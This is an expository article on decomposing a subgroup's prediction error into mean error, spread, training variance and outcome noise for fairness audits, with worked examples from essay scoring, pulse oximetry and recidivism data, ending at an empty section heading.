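# Splitting a Subgroup's Prediction Error into Bias and Variance, and What Each Part Means for Using the Model

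## What the parts of a group's error are

A predictive model takes recorded facts about a person, called features, and estimates something not yet known about them, such as the mark their essay deserves, their salary, or their risk of dying in intensive care. Its builders usually judge it by its average error over everyone in a test sample. That average can be low even if the model does badly for some of those people, so auditors also compute the average error separately for groups such as men and women, or native and non-native speakers. This is called group-wise or disaggregated evaluation.

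The differences between subgroups can be large. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) reports accuracies from 0.61 to 0.92 for predicting cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, across subgroups found by a search procedure. Part of that range may come from how common the condition was, since its frequency ran from 0.08 to 0.61 in the same subgroups. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) describes a similar check for language models, in which evaluators judge output in every language or accent by the criteria they use for the one where the model does best.

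Comparing groups requires a loss, a number for how wrong a single prediction is. The loss used here is the squared error, which is the square of the residual, and the residual is the prediction minus the observed outcome. If the model gives 61 to an essay that human graders gave 65, the residual is −4 and the squared error is 16. Squaring prevents errors in opposite directions from cancelling and gives large errors more weight, so one error of 10 counts as much as a hundred errors of 1. A group's mean squared error is the average of its squared errors, and the error gap is the difference in average loss between two groups. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) predicted ratings from the text of book reviews and found a mean squared error of 0.224 where the book's author was a man and 0.358 where the author was a woman, an error gap of 0.134.

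A gap in error between groups does not by itself prove that the model was badly made. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* traces unequal performance to sparse data, skewed data sets or modelling decisions, which the builders largely control. But outcomes can also be harder to predict in one group than in another. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that even the best possible model will not generally perform equally well across groups, because the groups differ in their features and outcomes.

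### Bias, variance and outcome noise

Collins, in a blog post on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's work on inconsistent judgement, illustrates two kinds of error with a bathroom scale. A scale that always reads four kilograms too heavy is biased. Kahneman calls a scale "noisy" if it gives a different reading each time the same person steps on it. In prediction, such a scale is said to have high variance, and "noise" means something else.

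Bias, in the statistical sense, is systematic error. It goes in the same direction in case after case, so collecting more cases does not average it out. In a group, it shows up as the mean error, or average residual, which is negative when the model underpredicts. A group can have a mean error of zero and still contain bias. For example, a scale that reads four kilograms too high for tall people and four too low for short people has a mean error of zero over a crowd with equal numbers of each. This is local bias, meaning systematic error for particular kinds of people that cancels out in the group's average.

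A claim about variance has to specify what varies. Training variance is how much the prediction for one person changes when the builders retrain the model on another sample or with another random seed. It resembles the spread in prices when ten estate agents, who each learned the trade on a different few dozen sales, value the same house. Their average may be exactly right even if their prices lie far apart. Answer variance is how much one fixed model's output changes when it is run again on the same case, much like an unsteady scale that gives different readings for the same object. The spread of errors is the variance of residuals across the people in a group for one fixed model. A single agent's errors are spread in this way if the agent prices one house on the street 30,000 too high and the next 30,000 too low.

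Outcome noise is the part of the error that comes from the outcomes rather than the model. For example, two identical flats on the same staircase can sell in the same week for different prices because one buyer was in a hurry. An agent who knows only the floor plan and the address can't predict both prices correctly. An agent who also knew about the hurried buyer would face less noise, because the amount of noise depends on which features are available. Chen and colleagues therefore describe it as the effect of unobserved variables.

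Outcome noise can give two groups different errors even when nothing is at fault. Suppose 10 in 100 patients of one kind die, and a model gives every patient of that kind a risk of exactly 0.10. The squared error is 0.81 for the ten who die and 0.01 for the ninety who live, which averages to 0.09. If 50 in 100 patients of another kind die and the model gives each of them a risk of exactly 0.50, the mean squared error is 0.25. That is nearly three times as large, although both predictions are as good as the features allow.

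The spread of errors in a group combines outcome noise, local bias and the chance effects of the particular training sample on the model. A large spread can come from any of these, alone or together, so it is harder to interpret than a large mean error.

### Statistical bias and unfairness

Outside statistics, "bias" usually means something else. In *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) call the word overloaded and say that in popular media it has come to mean that a model's performance differs unjustifiably for disadvantaged groups. *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide* (2024) notes that scientific papers also tend to use bias and unfairness interchangeably. The international standard it cites, ISO/IEC TR 24027, defines bias as a systematic difference in how objects, people or groups fare compared with others. Under a definition this broad,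 a model could count as biased because its errors vary more in one group than in another, even if the mean error is zero in both. In *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry*, Benner, Goel and Rea (2026) call the statistical quantity "mean error" to distinguish it from racial bias.

A model can have a measured mean error of zero for a group and still be unfair to it. Courts in some places use models that predict whether a defendant will commit a crime before trial, and the builders of such models usually measure crime by re-arrest. If the police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, the records overstate that group's offending. A model that matches those records perfectly will overstate it too, but its mean error will be zero because the auditor computes the residuals from the same records.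 Perfect measurement of crime would remove this problem but not every objection, since crime rates also reflect social arrangements that people may have good reason to reject.

A model can be unfair to a group even if its mean error for that group is zero. *FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) gives the example of automated essay scoring. A model with high bias against non-native speakers systematically lowers their scores, while one with high variance grades some of them accurately and others arbitrarily. Debelak counts both as fairness violations. Chen and colleagues go further and call any error gap "discrimination", but they say that this is an assumption and that in some domains such gaps would not be discriminatory. Classifying an error as bias or variance does not determine whether it wrongs anyone.

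### Two groups with the same error

Suppose that an essay-scoring model has a mean error of −4 marks in group A, with a standard deviation of 3, and a mean error of 0 in group B, with a standard deviation of 5. Mean squared error is the square of the mean error plus the variance of the residuals. That makes 16 + 9 = 25 for group A and 0 + 25 = 25 for group B. The error gap is zero, and an auditor who looked only at mean squared error would pass the model. Two pupils in each group are enough to reproduce the figures:

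| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Residuals | −7 and −1 | −5 and +5 |
| Mean error | −4 | 0 |
| Standard deviation | 3 | 5 |
| Mean squared error | 25 | 25 |
| Residuals after subtracting the mean error | −3 and +3 | −5 and +5 |
| Mean squared error after subtracting it | 9 | 25 |

Subtracting the mean error adds 4 marks to every prediction in group A and reduces the group's mean squared error from 25 to 9. One pupil's prediction gets worse, going from 1 mark too low to 3 marks too high, so that pupil's squared error rises from 1 to 9 while the other's falls from 49 to 9. Group B's mean error is already zero, so its predictions don't change. Equal error is a poor target for its own sake, because the correction creates a gap of 16 between the groups' mean squared errors, which were equal before, without making anyone in group B worse off.

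What to do about group B depends on where its 25 comes from, which the table does not show. Perhaps the two pupils wrote on different topics, and the model regularly marks one topic too low and the other too high. Then the spread is local bias, and a correction for each topic would remove it. Or perhaps the model cannot distinguish the two essays and gave both the same mark, while the human graders put them ten marks apart. In that case the midpoint is already the best available prediction, and the 25 is outcome noise. Or the model may have been trained on few essays like these, and another training sample would have led to quite different marks.

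Pulse oximeters, the fingertip devices that estimate blood oxygen from light passing through the skin, are one example. Benner and colleagues use pooled figures from an earlier meta-analysis that compared oximeter readings with blood samples. The mean error was 1.16 percentage points for Black patients and 0.44 for White patients, and the standard deviations were 4.48 and 3.80. Adding the square of the mean error to the square of the standard deviation gives a mean squared error of about 21.4 for Black patients and 14.6 for White patients, a gap of 6.8. The squared mean errors account for about 1.2 of that gap, and the wider scatter in readings for Black patients accounts for the other 5.6. If a manufacturer removed the mean error in both groups, over four fifths of the gap would remain.

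The smaller part of a group's error can still do harm. Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, tested five devices on 903 patients in English intensive care units. At the same true oxygen level, readings were on average 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for patients with dark skin than for those with light skin, yet total error showed no clear pattern by skin tone. Most of the total error was scatter. The devices also read too high at low oxygen levels and too low at high ones, so the upward shift increased the error at low levels and reduced it at high ones. But the devices missed more cases of low oxygen in patients with dark skin. Among patients whose true level was 92% or below, the share of readings above 94% was 5.3 to 35.3 percentage points higher for dark skin than for light skin, depending on the device.

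Studies of these devices differ on which part of the error is the main problem. In *Accuracy and Bias of Pulse Oximetry in the Intensive Care Unit*, two of three oximeters did not meet the US Food and Drug Administration's 2013 guidance, and the main concern was random error. The data did not show a skin-tone bias but could not rule out a small one. Random error that large makes a small bias hard to detect, so this result is weaker evidence against a bias than it may seem.

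### Where the split comes from

Statisticians had long studied the balance between bias and variance when Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992) set it out for machine learning in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*. They compare a model's prediction with the average outcome among all cases that share the same features, which is the best possible prediction under squared error. They then imagine training the model many times on fresh samples of the same size. Bias is the difference between the average of those predictions and the best possible prediction. Variance is the spread of the predictions around their average.

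The dilemma is that reducing either bias or variance tends to increase the other. A nearest-neighbour model, for example, predicts for a new case by averaging the outcomes of the most similar cases in its training data. If it averages over nearly all the data, everyone gets about the same prediction, and a new sample hardly changes it, but Geman and colleagues note that the predictions are systematically off toward the population average. If it uses only the outcome of the nearest case, there is less bias, but the prediction depends on who happened to be in the sample. The choice is especially hard for a small group, because a wide average draws mostly on people outside the group and a narrow one rests on very few people within it.

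Chen and colleagues applied the decomposition to each of two groups and took the difference, which splits the error gap into gaps in bias, variance and noise. They proved that when outcome noise differs between the groups, a model can have equal expected loss in both only if it gets additional information or takes on extra bias or variance. Much of the research at the time tried to equalise errors by constraining the model. When noise differs and the model gets no new information, equalising errors means making predictions worse for some people.

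An outside auditor often cannot retrain a model and has only the finished model and a table of its predictions. Debelak uses only the model's residuals and searches for groups in which their mean or spread shifts. The statistical tests come from psychometrics, the study of mental measurement, where researchers have examined the fairness of educational tests since the 1960s. Debelak uses "variance" to mean variation over people, whereas Geman and Chen use it to mean variation over training samples. Debelak takes high variance in a protected group to mean that the model has learned that group's features less well than the majority's. That is one possible cause, but group B shows that outcome noise can produce the same spread even when the model has learned everything it could.

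### Correct, collect, measure or restrict

The parts of a group's error help whoever is responsible for a deployed model decide whether to correct the model, gather more data, measure something new, or restrict how people use it. According to Chen and colleagues, a gap in bias between groups indicates that the type of model is too inflexible to fit both groups well. They recommend collecting more training cases for a gap in variance and measuring additional variables for a gap in noise. Debelak similarly suggests changing the training objective when the problem is bias and collecting data when it is variance.

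A wrong diagnosis can waste a lot of time. Adding 4 marks to group A's scores takes an afternoon, while collecting a new sample of graded essays may take a year and would do almost nothing for group B if its error is outcome noise. Better measurement sometimes reduces more than one part of the error. Benner and colleagues argue that oximeters with light of a single wavelength would have both a smaller mean error and less scatter, though their estimate depends on extrapolating to skin without melanin. Until better devices exist, the remaining option is to rely less on the readings. Martin and colleagues advise clinicians to interpret them alongside other clinical information and to give trends more weight than single values, particularly for patients with darker skin.

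## Choosing what varies and which loss to split

Chen and colleagues measure variance across retrained models, whereas Debelak measures it across the people in a group. Variance across people can be large even if every retraining produces the same model. In that case, adding more training cases of the same kind, which Chen and colleagues recommend for reducing variance, probably won't help the group much.

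A variance has no meaning until someone specifies what varies and what stays fixed, and the algebra does not determine that choice. Heskes (2025), in *Bias-variance decompositions*, points out that the derivation depends on the distribution of the predictions, not on where that distribution comes from. Wood, Mu and Brown (2022), in *Bias-Variance Decompositions for Margin Losses*, apply one formula to any randomness in the model or its training data, including random starting weights. An auditor can therefore put the wrong kind of variation into a correct formula and get a plausible number.

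### Four things that can vary

| What varies | What stays fixed | What the auditor needs | What the variance measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| The people in a group | The model | One table of predictions and outcomes | Spread of errors: how much the residual differs from person to person |
| The trained model | The person and the training procedure | The training code and data, and the means to retrain many times | Training variance: how much a person's prediction depends on the training sample and random seed |
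| The answer | The person and the model | Permission to run the same case many times | Answer variance: how much the output changes when nothing else has |
| The test sample | The model and the population | One test sample, with enough people from each group | Sampling error: how much the audit's own figures would move if it had tested other people |

*Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2023) shows how little can be learned about training variance from one model. Cooper and colleagues trained 100 logistic regression models on different subsamples of COMPAS, a data set on reoffending. All 100 models predicted that one person in the test set would reoffend, but they split evenly on another person. A court using any one of these models would get a definite prediction for both people, and running that model again would give the same two predictions. Cooper and colleagues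 therefore treat the disagreement as a property of the learning process, not of an individual model.

Self-consistency is the chance that two retrained models put the same person in the same class. With random forests, which combine many decision trees, about half of the people in the COMPAS test set scored below 0.7, and nearly a quarter scored about 0.5, the same as a coin toss. Scores were almost the same across racial groups in that data set, but in a census data set on income, predictions were less consistent for men than for women.

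Sampling error is the only one of the four that shrinks when the auditor tests more people. In the essay-scoring group, the errors have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5 marks. If the auditor tests 100 pupils, the standard error of the measured mean error is 5/√100, or 0.5 marks. With 10,000 pupils it is 0.05 marks. The variance of the errors is about 25 in both audits, because it depends on the pupils and the model.

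To estimate the uncertainty in a gap between two groups, Chen and colleagues add the groups' sampling variances. Each is the variance of the individual losses in that group divided by the number of people tested. The smaller group usually contributes most of the total. When they predicted from census data whether people earned over $50,000, the gap in error rate between men and women was 0.085, with a 95% interval of plus or minus 0.069. The true gap could plausibly be 0.02 or 0.15, so dividing the estimate into parts would be unreliable.

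Debelak writes that a shift in the variance of residuals shows where a model is "unreliable or unstable" for a group. It is fair to call a model with widely scattered residuals unreliable, because users can't count on any one prediction being close. But scattered residuals don't imply that the model is unstable, since a fixed scoring model may have them even if it gives the same essay the same mark every time.

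### An identity for one fixed model

Take one person in a group and write f for the model's prediction, y for the observed outcome and r = f − y for the residual. Let m be the group's mean error. The residual equals m + (r − m), and squaring that gives

r² = m² + 2m(r − m) + (r − m)².

Now average over everyone in the group. The deviations r − m average to zero, because m is the average of r, so the middle term disappears:

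**mean squared error = (mean error)² + spread of errors.**

This requires no assumption about the model or the data. It also holds exactly within a test sample if the auditor computes the variance by dividing by the number of people. Many statistics programs divide by one less than that number, which makes the two sides differ slightly.

Splitting the spread further takes one more quantity, the expected outcome μ. This is the average outcome among all members of the group who share the person's features. The residual is then (f − μ) + (μ − y). A fixed model gives everyone with the same features the same prediction, so f − μ is a single number for all of them, while μ − y averages to zero among them. The two parts are therefore uncorrelated, and their variances add up:

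**spread of errors = average outcome noise + variance of (prediction − expected outcome).**

In the essay group with residuals of −5 and +5, the entire mean squared error of 25 could belong to either term, depending on whether the two pupils' features differ.

An auditor can split the error into mean error and spread using any table of predictions and outcomes. Splitting the spread further is harder because nobody observes μ, and estimating it takes repeated outcomes or further assumptions. The test must also use people whose outcomes the model was not trained on. Otherwise its predictions will lean towards the random variation in those outcomes, and the noise will look smaller than it is.

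The definition of μ includes the group because classifiers are often built without that information. Chen and colleagues, for example, left gender and ethnicity out of their classifiers' features. Two people from different groups with identical features then get the same prediction. If the average outcome for such people differs between the groups, the prediction must be systematically wrong for at least one group. Under the definition used here, that error counts as bias. If the auditor instead averaged over both groups, the same error would count as noise.

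### An identity for a training procedure

Suppose that the builders could train the model again and again on fresh samples of the same size. Write f̄ for the average of all the resulting predictions for one person, and b = f̄ − μ for the bias at that person's features. The residual of any one of the trained models then has three pieces:

f − y = (f − f̄) + (f̄ − μ) + (μ − y).

The difference f − f̄ averages to zero over retrainings, and μ − y averages to zero over possible outcomes. The two are independent because the training samples do not contain this person's outcome. The cross terms therefore vanish when we square the error and average it, so the person's expected squared error is training variance + b² + outcome noise. Geman and colleagues made this decomposition standard in machine learning.

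For a group, one averages these terms over its members. The average of b² is not the square of the average b, and the algebra from the fixed model divides it in the same way, into a squared mean and a variance over people:

**expected error = average noise + (mean bias)² + variance of local bias + average training variance.**

Most papers stop at three terms and call the average of b² "bias". *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) calls "squared bias" a misnomer, since Geman's bias term already contains the square. Chen and colleagues also average the bias term over the members of each group. A large "bias" in their sense may therefore be entirely local bias, in which case shifting all the group's predictions by a constant would not help.

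### Where training variance shows up in a single model

Although both identities contain a variance, the spread of errors is not an estimate of training variance plus some noise. A small invented example shows why.

Suppose a group has two kinds of essay in equal numbers. Human graders give one kind 60 marks on average and the other 70, with an outcome noise of 4 for each. Averaged over retrainings, the model predicts 57 and 69. Any single trained model is 2 marks above or below each average, with equal probability, so the training variance is 4. The biases are −3 and −1, so the mean bias is −2 and the variance of local bias is 1. The expected squared error is 4 (outcome noise) + 4 (squared mean bias) + 1 (variance of local bias) + 4 (training variance) = 13.

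An auditor's findings about the single deployed model depend on these figures and also on whether a training sample that raises one prediction tends to raise the other.

| Trained model | Predictions | Mean error | Spread of errors | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions move together: both high | 59 and 71 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Predictions move together: both low | 55 and 67 | −4 | 5 | 21 |
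| Predictions move oppositely: 60-mark essays high | 59 and 67 | −2 | 5 | 9 |
| Predictions move oppositely: 70-mark essays high | 55 and 71 | −2 | 13 | 17 |

The mean squared error averages 13 in both scenarios. If the predictions move together, all the training variance ends up in the mean error, and the spread is 5 whichever model the builders happen to get. If they move in opposite directions, the mean error is always −2 and the training variance appears in the spread, which averages 9. The general rule is that, averaged over retrainings,

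**spread of errors = average noise + variance of local bias + average training variance − variance of the group's mean error between retrainings.**

So a modest spread doesn't rule out high training variance. Whole-group shifts seem especially likely for small groups, where a few training cases may set the level of the whole group's predictions.

Someone who deploys the model that predicts 55 and 67 is right to add 4 marks to the group's predicted scores, even though half of the error came from bad luck in training. But this correction is right only for that model. If the builders retrain it and get the version that predicts 59 and 71, adding the same 4 marks changes the mean error from zero to +4.

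### Zero-one loss

The derivations so far depend on squaring the error. Many classifier audits instead use zero-one loss, which counts wrong predictions, and its bias and variance parts don't simply add up.

Domingos, in *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition*, defines the parts for any loss. The "main prediction" for a person is the value that differs least, on average, from the predictions of all the retrained models. It is their mean under squared loss, their median under absolute loss and the majority class under zero-one loss. The optimal prediction is the one with the lowest expected loss given the person's features. Bias is the loss of the main prediction measured against the optimal one. Variance is the average loss of the individual models' predictions measured against the main prediction, and noise is the loss that remains even for the optimal prediction. For two classes, Domingos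 proves that

**expected error = c₁ × noise + bias + c₂ × variance.**

Under squared loss, c₁ and c₂ are both 1. Under zero-one loss, c₁ is 2p − 1, where p is the share of retrained models that pick the optimal class, and c₂ is +1 if the majority of retrained models picks the optimal class and −1 if it doesn't. The minus sign arises because, with only two classes, every model that disagrees with the majority is right when the majority is wrong about someone.

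Suppose a person's outcome is certain, so there is no noise, and 40% of the retrained models predict it correctly. The majority is wrong, so the bias is 1. The 40% that disagree with the majority make the variance 0.4, and the expected error is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. Removing the variance, for instance by letting all the models vote and using the winning class, raises the error from 0.6 to 1 because the vote is always wrong.

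Under squared loss, with the correct class coded as 1 and the other as 0, the same predictions average 0.4. The squared bias is then 0.36 and the variance is 0.24, which again add up to 0.6. If the builders average the models and keep the 0.4 as a score, the squared error falls to 0.36. Reducing variance by averaging therefore helps this person only if the builders don't round the average to a class.

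If 60% of the models classify a second person correctly, that person's expected error is 0.4, and a majority vote reduces it to 0. The average error for the two people is 0.5 with or without the vote. Domingos's "net variance", which counts variance as negative wherever the majority is wrong, is zero for this pair, even though each person's predicted class differs from the majority prediction in 40% of retrainings.

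Chen and colleagues use Domingos's factors for each group and extend the result to false positive and false negative rates. *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (2022), on fair image classifiers, uses the same construction. For zero-one loss, the group's variance term is therefore a net variance, which can be zero or negative even when the group's predictions are highly arbitrary. A low value is not evidence of stable predictions unless the auditor also reports the unsigned variance.

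The noise term is also harder to interpret. Suppose that in two groups the optimal class is wrong for 20% of people, whatever their features. In group A every retrained model picks the optimal class, so c₁ is 1 and the error is 0.2, all of it noise. In group B only 70% of the retrained models pick it for any given person, so c₁ is 0.4. The noise term is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, the variance is 0.3 and the error is 0.38. The noise term is smaller in group B than in group A, although outcomes are equally unpredictable in both.

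When one compares two models under squared loss, the noise cancels because it is independent of the model. Under zero-one loss it may not cancel, because the weight on the noise depends on how often the retrained models pick the optimal class, which differs from model to model. Chen and colleagues suggest that noise cancels in model comparisons, which seems inconsistent with their acknowledgment in an appendix that even constant noise doesn't cancel between groups under zero-one loss.

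*Variance and Bias for General Loss Functions* (James, 2003) traces such trouble to two meanings of "variance": how much the predictions vary, and how much error their variation causes, which the paper calls the "variance effect". The two are equal under squared loss but can differ under other losses. In one example with three classes, two classifiers both choose the same wrong class in half of their retrainings, so both have a variance of 0.5. In the remaining retrainings, the first classifier mostly predicts the most likely class, and its variance lowers the error rate by 0.01. The second mostly predicts the least likely class, and its variance raises the error rate by 0.11.

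James also shows that Domingos's factors depend on bias and variance. For two classes, c₂ is 1 − 2 × bias, and c₁ is (1 − 2 × bias) × (1 − 2 × variance). Because bias and variance are multiplied together, a statement such as "30% of this group's error rate is variance" has no definite meaning.

It is less clear how often this matters in practice. In a simulation with 26 classes, James found that a decision tree's predicted class differed from its majority class 25.1% of the time, but this raised its error rate by only 8.2 percentage points. Across the seven classifiers in the simulation, however, the rate of differing from the majority class and the resulting increase in error had a correlation of 99%, and variance did not reduce the overall error in any of the examples. Domingos tested decision trees on 30 data sets, assuming no noise, and found that variance reduced error on the cases where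 the majority was wrong, which typically offset much of the error it added elsewhere. These results are averages over whole test sets. The reversal is more likely in the groups that subgroup audits look for, because the model is often wrong in them.

Studies that retrain a model in the same way can still report different variances, because they define variance differently. Cooper and colleagues compare the retrained models' predictions in pairs, while Domingos compares each model's prediction with the majority's. If 60% of the models predict one label and 40% predict the other, Domingos's variance is 0.4 and the pairwise variance is about 0.48.

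### Which losses split cleanly

Researchers have proposed at least half a dozen other ways of splitting zero-one loss, and each lacks some desirable property. Kohavi and Wolpert, for example, treated the class probabilities as numbers and used squared differences, which makes the parts add up. But James and Domingos both object that this method attributes bias even to the best possible classifier. If 70% of people with certain features repay their loans, predicting repayment for all of them makes the fewest mistakes, but the squared bias of that rule under Kohavi and Wolpert's method is (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09.

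When *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* reviewed this work, the exact conditions under which a loss splits additively were still an open question. Heskes answers it for a broad class of losses. Write ℓ(t, y) for the loss from predicting y when the outcome is t. The outcome T and the prediction Y both vary, independently of each other. Let t₀ be the single prediction with the lowest expected loss against the outcomes, and y₀ the single value from which the predictions have the lowest expected loss. A loss has a "clean" decomposition if, for every distribution of outcomes and predictions,

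**expected loss = E[ℓ(T, t₀)] + ℓ(t₀, y₀) + E[ℓ(y₀, Y)],**

where E stands for the average. The terms are noise, bias and variance. The noise does not depend on the predictions, and the variance does not depend on the outcomes. The bias depends on both, but only through the two central values t₀ and y₀. There are no changing signs or weights.

Heskes then considers losses that are continuous, never negative, and zero only when the prediction equals the outcome. The theorem is that such a loss can have a clean decomposition only if it is a g-Bregman divergence. An ordinary Bregman divergence starts from a curve A that bends upwards everywhere. The loss is the height of the curve at the outcome t, minus the height at t of the straight line that touches the curve at the prediction y:

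D(t, y) = A(t) − A(y) − A′(y)(t − y).

With A(y) = y², this is the squared error, (t − y)². The "g" stands for a reversible change of scale applied to both the outcome and the prediction before computing the loss. If g is the logarithm, for example, the squared error becomes the squared difference between the logarithms of predicted and actual salary. Among the losses in Heskes's class that treat outcome and prediction symmetrically, only squared distances of this kind have a clean decomposition.

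That excludes absolute error, because the size of the bias does not determine how much absolute error it causes. In an example from James, the outcome is 0, 1 or 2, and the model always predicts 2. If the probabilities of the outcomes are 0.05, 0.50 and 0.45, the median is 1, so the bias is 1. The average error is 0.6 when predicting 2 and 0.5 when predicting the median, so the bias adds 0.1. If the probabilities are 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05, the median and the bias are unchanged, but the bias adds 0.9.

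Heskes draws the same conclusion for zero-one loss. The theorem requires a continuous loss, and zero-one loss does not obviously meet that requirement because it jumps from 0 to 1, but we can check the result directly. Suppose again that 40% of the retrained models predict class 1 and 60% predict class 0. The expected error is 0.6 if the true class is 1 and 0.4 if it is 0. A clean variance would be the same in both cases, so the bias would have to differ by 0.2 between them. But the bias is itself a zero-one loss, so its two values can only be 0 or 1 and cannot differ by 0.2.

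Three widely used losses remain. Squared error is the obvious choice for marks, salaries and other quantities. The Brier score is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 0 or 1. Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. In *A Generalized Bias-Variance Decomposition for Bregman Divergences*, Pfau (2025) gives a short proof of the decomposition that covers all three losses, and notes that language models are commonly trained with cross-entropy.

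Suppose two retrained models assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 to an event. Under the Brier score, the central prediction is their average, 0.7, and the variance is 0.04. The expected loss is 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.13 if the event happens and 0.49 + 0.04 = 0.53 if it doesn't. Under cross-entropy, the central prediction is 0.75, which comes from taking the geometric mean of the models' probabilities for the event and for its absence, then rescaling the two means so that they add up to 1. The variance is about 0.11. The expected loss is 0.29 + 0.11 = 0.40 if the event happens and 1.39 + 0.11 = 1.50 if it doesn't. Under both losses, the variance is the same whether or not the event happens, as a clean decomposition requires.

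The Brier score is usually more convenient than cross-entropy for comparing groups. Its central prediction is a plain average, so both squared-loss identities apply unchanged, including the division of bias into a mean part and a local part. Cross-entropy also becomes infinite if even one retrained model gives zero probability to an outcome that occurs.

Some training losses need more care. Wood and colleagues study losses that reward a classifier for a large score in the right direction, and show that the logistic loss, a form of cross-entropy, splits cleanly around the average score. AdaBoost's exponential loss does not, because its variance term depends on the outcome. Converting the scores to probabilities first makes a split possible, but some boosted models that classify well give poor probabilities.

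### Split the scores before applying a threshold

Most classifiers first produce a probability, then compare it with a threshold to assign a class. An auditor who can get the probabilities should split the error in them into bias and variance, and report the error rate of the final classes separately, without splitting it.

Thresholding can exaggerate or hide variation between retrained models. With a threshold of 0.5, two models that give someone probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 put that person in different classes, although the probabilities are nearly equal. Two others that give 0.55 and 0.95 put the person in the same class, although the variance of their probabilities is 400 times as large. A change of class may matter a great deal to the person, so it should be measured separately, for example with Cooper and colleagues' self-consistency.

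Thresholding can also create a mean error where the scores have none. In the earlier example, 10 in 100 patients die and the model gives every patient a risk of exactly 0.10, so the mean error of the scores is zero. At a threshold of 0.5, the model classifies every patient as surviving, and no rule based on the same features could make fewer mistakes. Yet if the auditor codes survival as 0 and death as 1, the mean error is −0.10, and the model appears to underpredict deaths. If a vendor supplies only the classes, the auditor can still compute this mean error but cannot tell whether it comes from the model's risk estimates or from the threshold.

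As Heskes notes, losses that split cleanly into bias and variance, such as squared error, are sensitive to outliers, and a few extreme cases can dominate a small group's mean squared error. Absolute error is less sensitive to them, so reporting it next to the split is a useful check. If the gap between two groups is large in squared error but almost absent in absolute error, the auditor should look at the most extreme residuals before deciding what kind of error the group has.

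## Splitting the error of one fixed model

To split one fixed model's error by group, the auditor adds a column of group labels to the table of predictions and outcomes, even if the model never uses those labels. The audit method in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) requires only held-out data of this kind.

### A procedure for known groups

If the auditor knows in advance which groups to compare, the procedure has five steps:

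1. Subtract each person's outcome from the prediction to get the residual.
2. Average the residuals in each group. Compare each mean error with zero, then with the other group's.
3. Subtract each group's own mean error from its residuals.
4. Square these centred residuals and average them in each group. The results are the spreads of errors.
5. Plot the mean residual and the spread against the prediction, with a separate line for each group.

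Suppose the auditor tests 100 pupils from each of the earlier essay groups, with mean errors of −4 and 0 and standard deviations of 3 and 5. The standard error of the difference in mean error is √(9/100 + 25/100), or about 0.58, so the difference of 4 marks is almost seven standard errors. The variances are 9 and 25, a difference of 16. If the residuals are roughly normal, the standard error of the difference in variance is about 3.8, so this difference is a little over four standard errors. Chance alone would therefore be very unlikely to produce either difference.

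Published figures may use the opposite sign. The College Board, for example, marks overprediction of students' first-year grades with a minus sign.

Step 3 matters most when the groups differ in size. Suppose 40 pupils have a mean error of −4, another 360 have a mean error of 0, and the spread is 9 in both groups. The mean over all 400 is −0.4. If the auditor subtracts this overall mean from everyone's residuals, the average squared result is about 22.0 in the small group and 9.2 in the large one. The small group's errors then appear far more scattered, although the groups differ only in their means.

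The plots in step 5 show patterns that a group's averages can hide. Sorting people into about ten bins by prediction is usually enough. If a group's mean residuals form a flat line below zero, the model underpredicts by the same amount throughout. If the line crosses zero, the group has local bias. A flat line doesn't rule out local bias, because people with different features may get the same prediction, and their errors may cancel out within a bin.

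The plot of spreads shows whether one group's errors are more spread out only because its predictions are higher. If a model's errors are typically 10% of a person's salary, a group that earns twice as much will have four times the error variance. With yes-or-no outcomes, the spread depends on the prediction even when the model is perfect, as with the earlier patients whose risks were 0.10 and 0.50. It is therefore best to compare the groups' spreads at equal predictions.

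### Comparing people with the same outcome

An auditor could instead compare people who had the same outcome, but this measures something different and can reverse the result. In *The many dimensions of algorithmic fairness in educational applications*, Loukina, Madnani and Zechner (2019) studied a test of spoken English that human graders scored from 1 to 4. Their test set had 188 native speakers of each of six languages. They examined a real scoring engine and also artificial models whose workings they knew completely.

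One artificial model was a regression on random numbers, so it gave everyone roughly the average mark, about 2.76. Human graders gave German speakers 3.35 on average and Japanese speakers 2.29. The model therefore marked German speakers about 0.6 too low and Japanese speakers almost 0.5 too high, although it had no information about anyone's language.

A much better model used the human score plus random noise, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.83 with the human scores. It still lowered the German speakers' average from 3.35 to 3.16, because noise in the input pulls predictions towards the overall average, which lowers a high-scoring group's average. Among responses with the same human score, the model's errors did not differ significantly by language. Loukina and colleagues conclude that developers should make such a model more accurate in general, especially at the ends of the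 scale, and that looking for quirks in how it handles German speakers would be counterproductive.

With the real engine, the mean error for German speakers was 0.11 points lower than for Spanish speakers overall, but 0.16 points higher among responses with the same human score. The overall difference matters to someone who uses the machine scores to estimate a group's average ability, while the difference at the same human score matters to two candidates whom human graders would rate equally. Loukina and colleagues consider a failure on the second comparison unacceptable in a high-stakes international test.

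In the noisy artificial model, German speakers have higher human scores on average than other people with the same machine score. Plotting against the prediction, as in step 5, would therefore show a bias against German speakers that disappears when the auditor holds the human score constant. It counts as bias in the sense used here because the expected outcome takes the group into account.

*Source code for rsmtool.fairness_utils*, by Loukina, Biggs and Madnani, is a free implementation that needs only columns of machine scores, human scores and group labels. Its "overall score accuracy" measure compares squared errors without centring the errors first, so it mixes mean error with spread. To compare spreads alone, the auditor must do step 3 first.

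### How FairTree searches for groups

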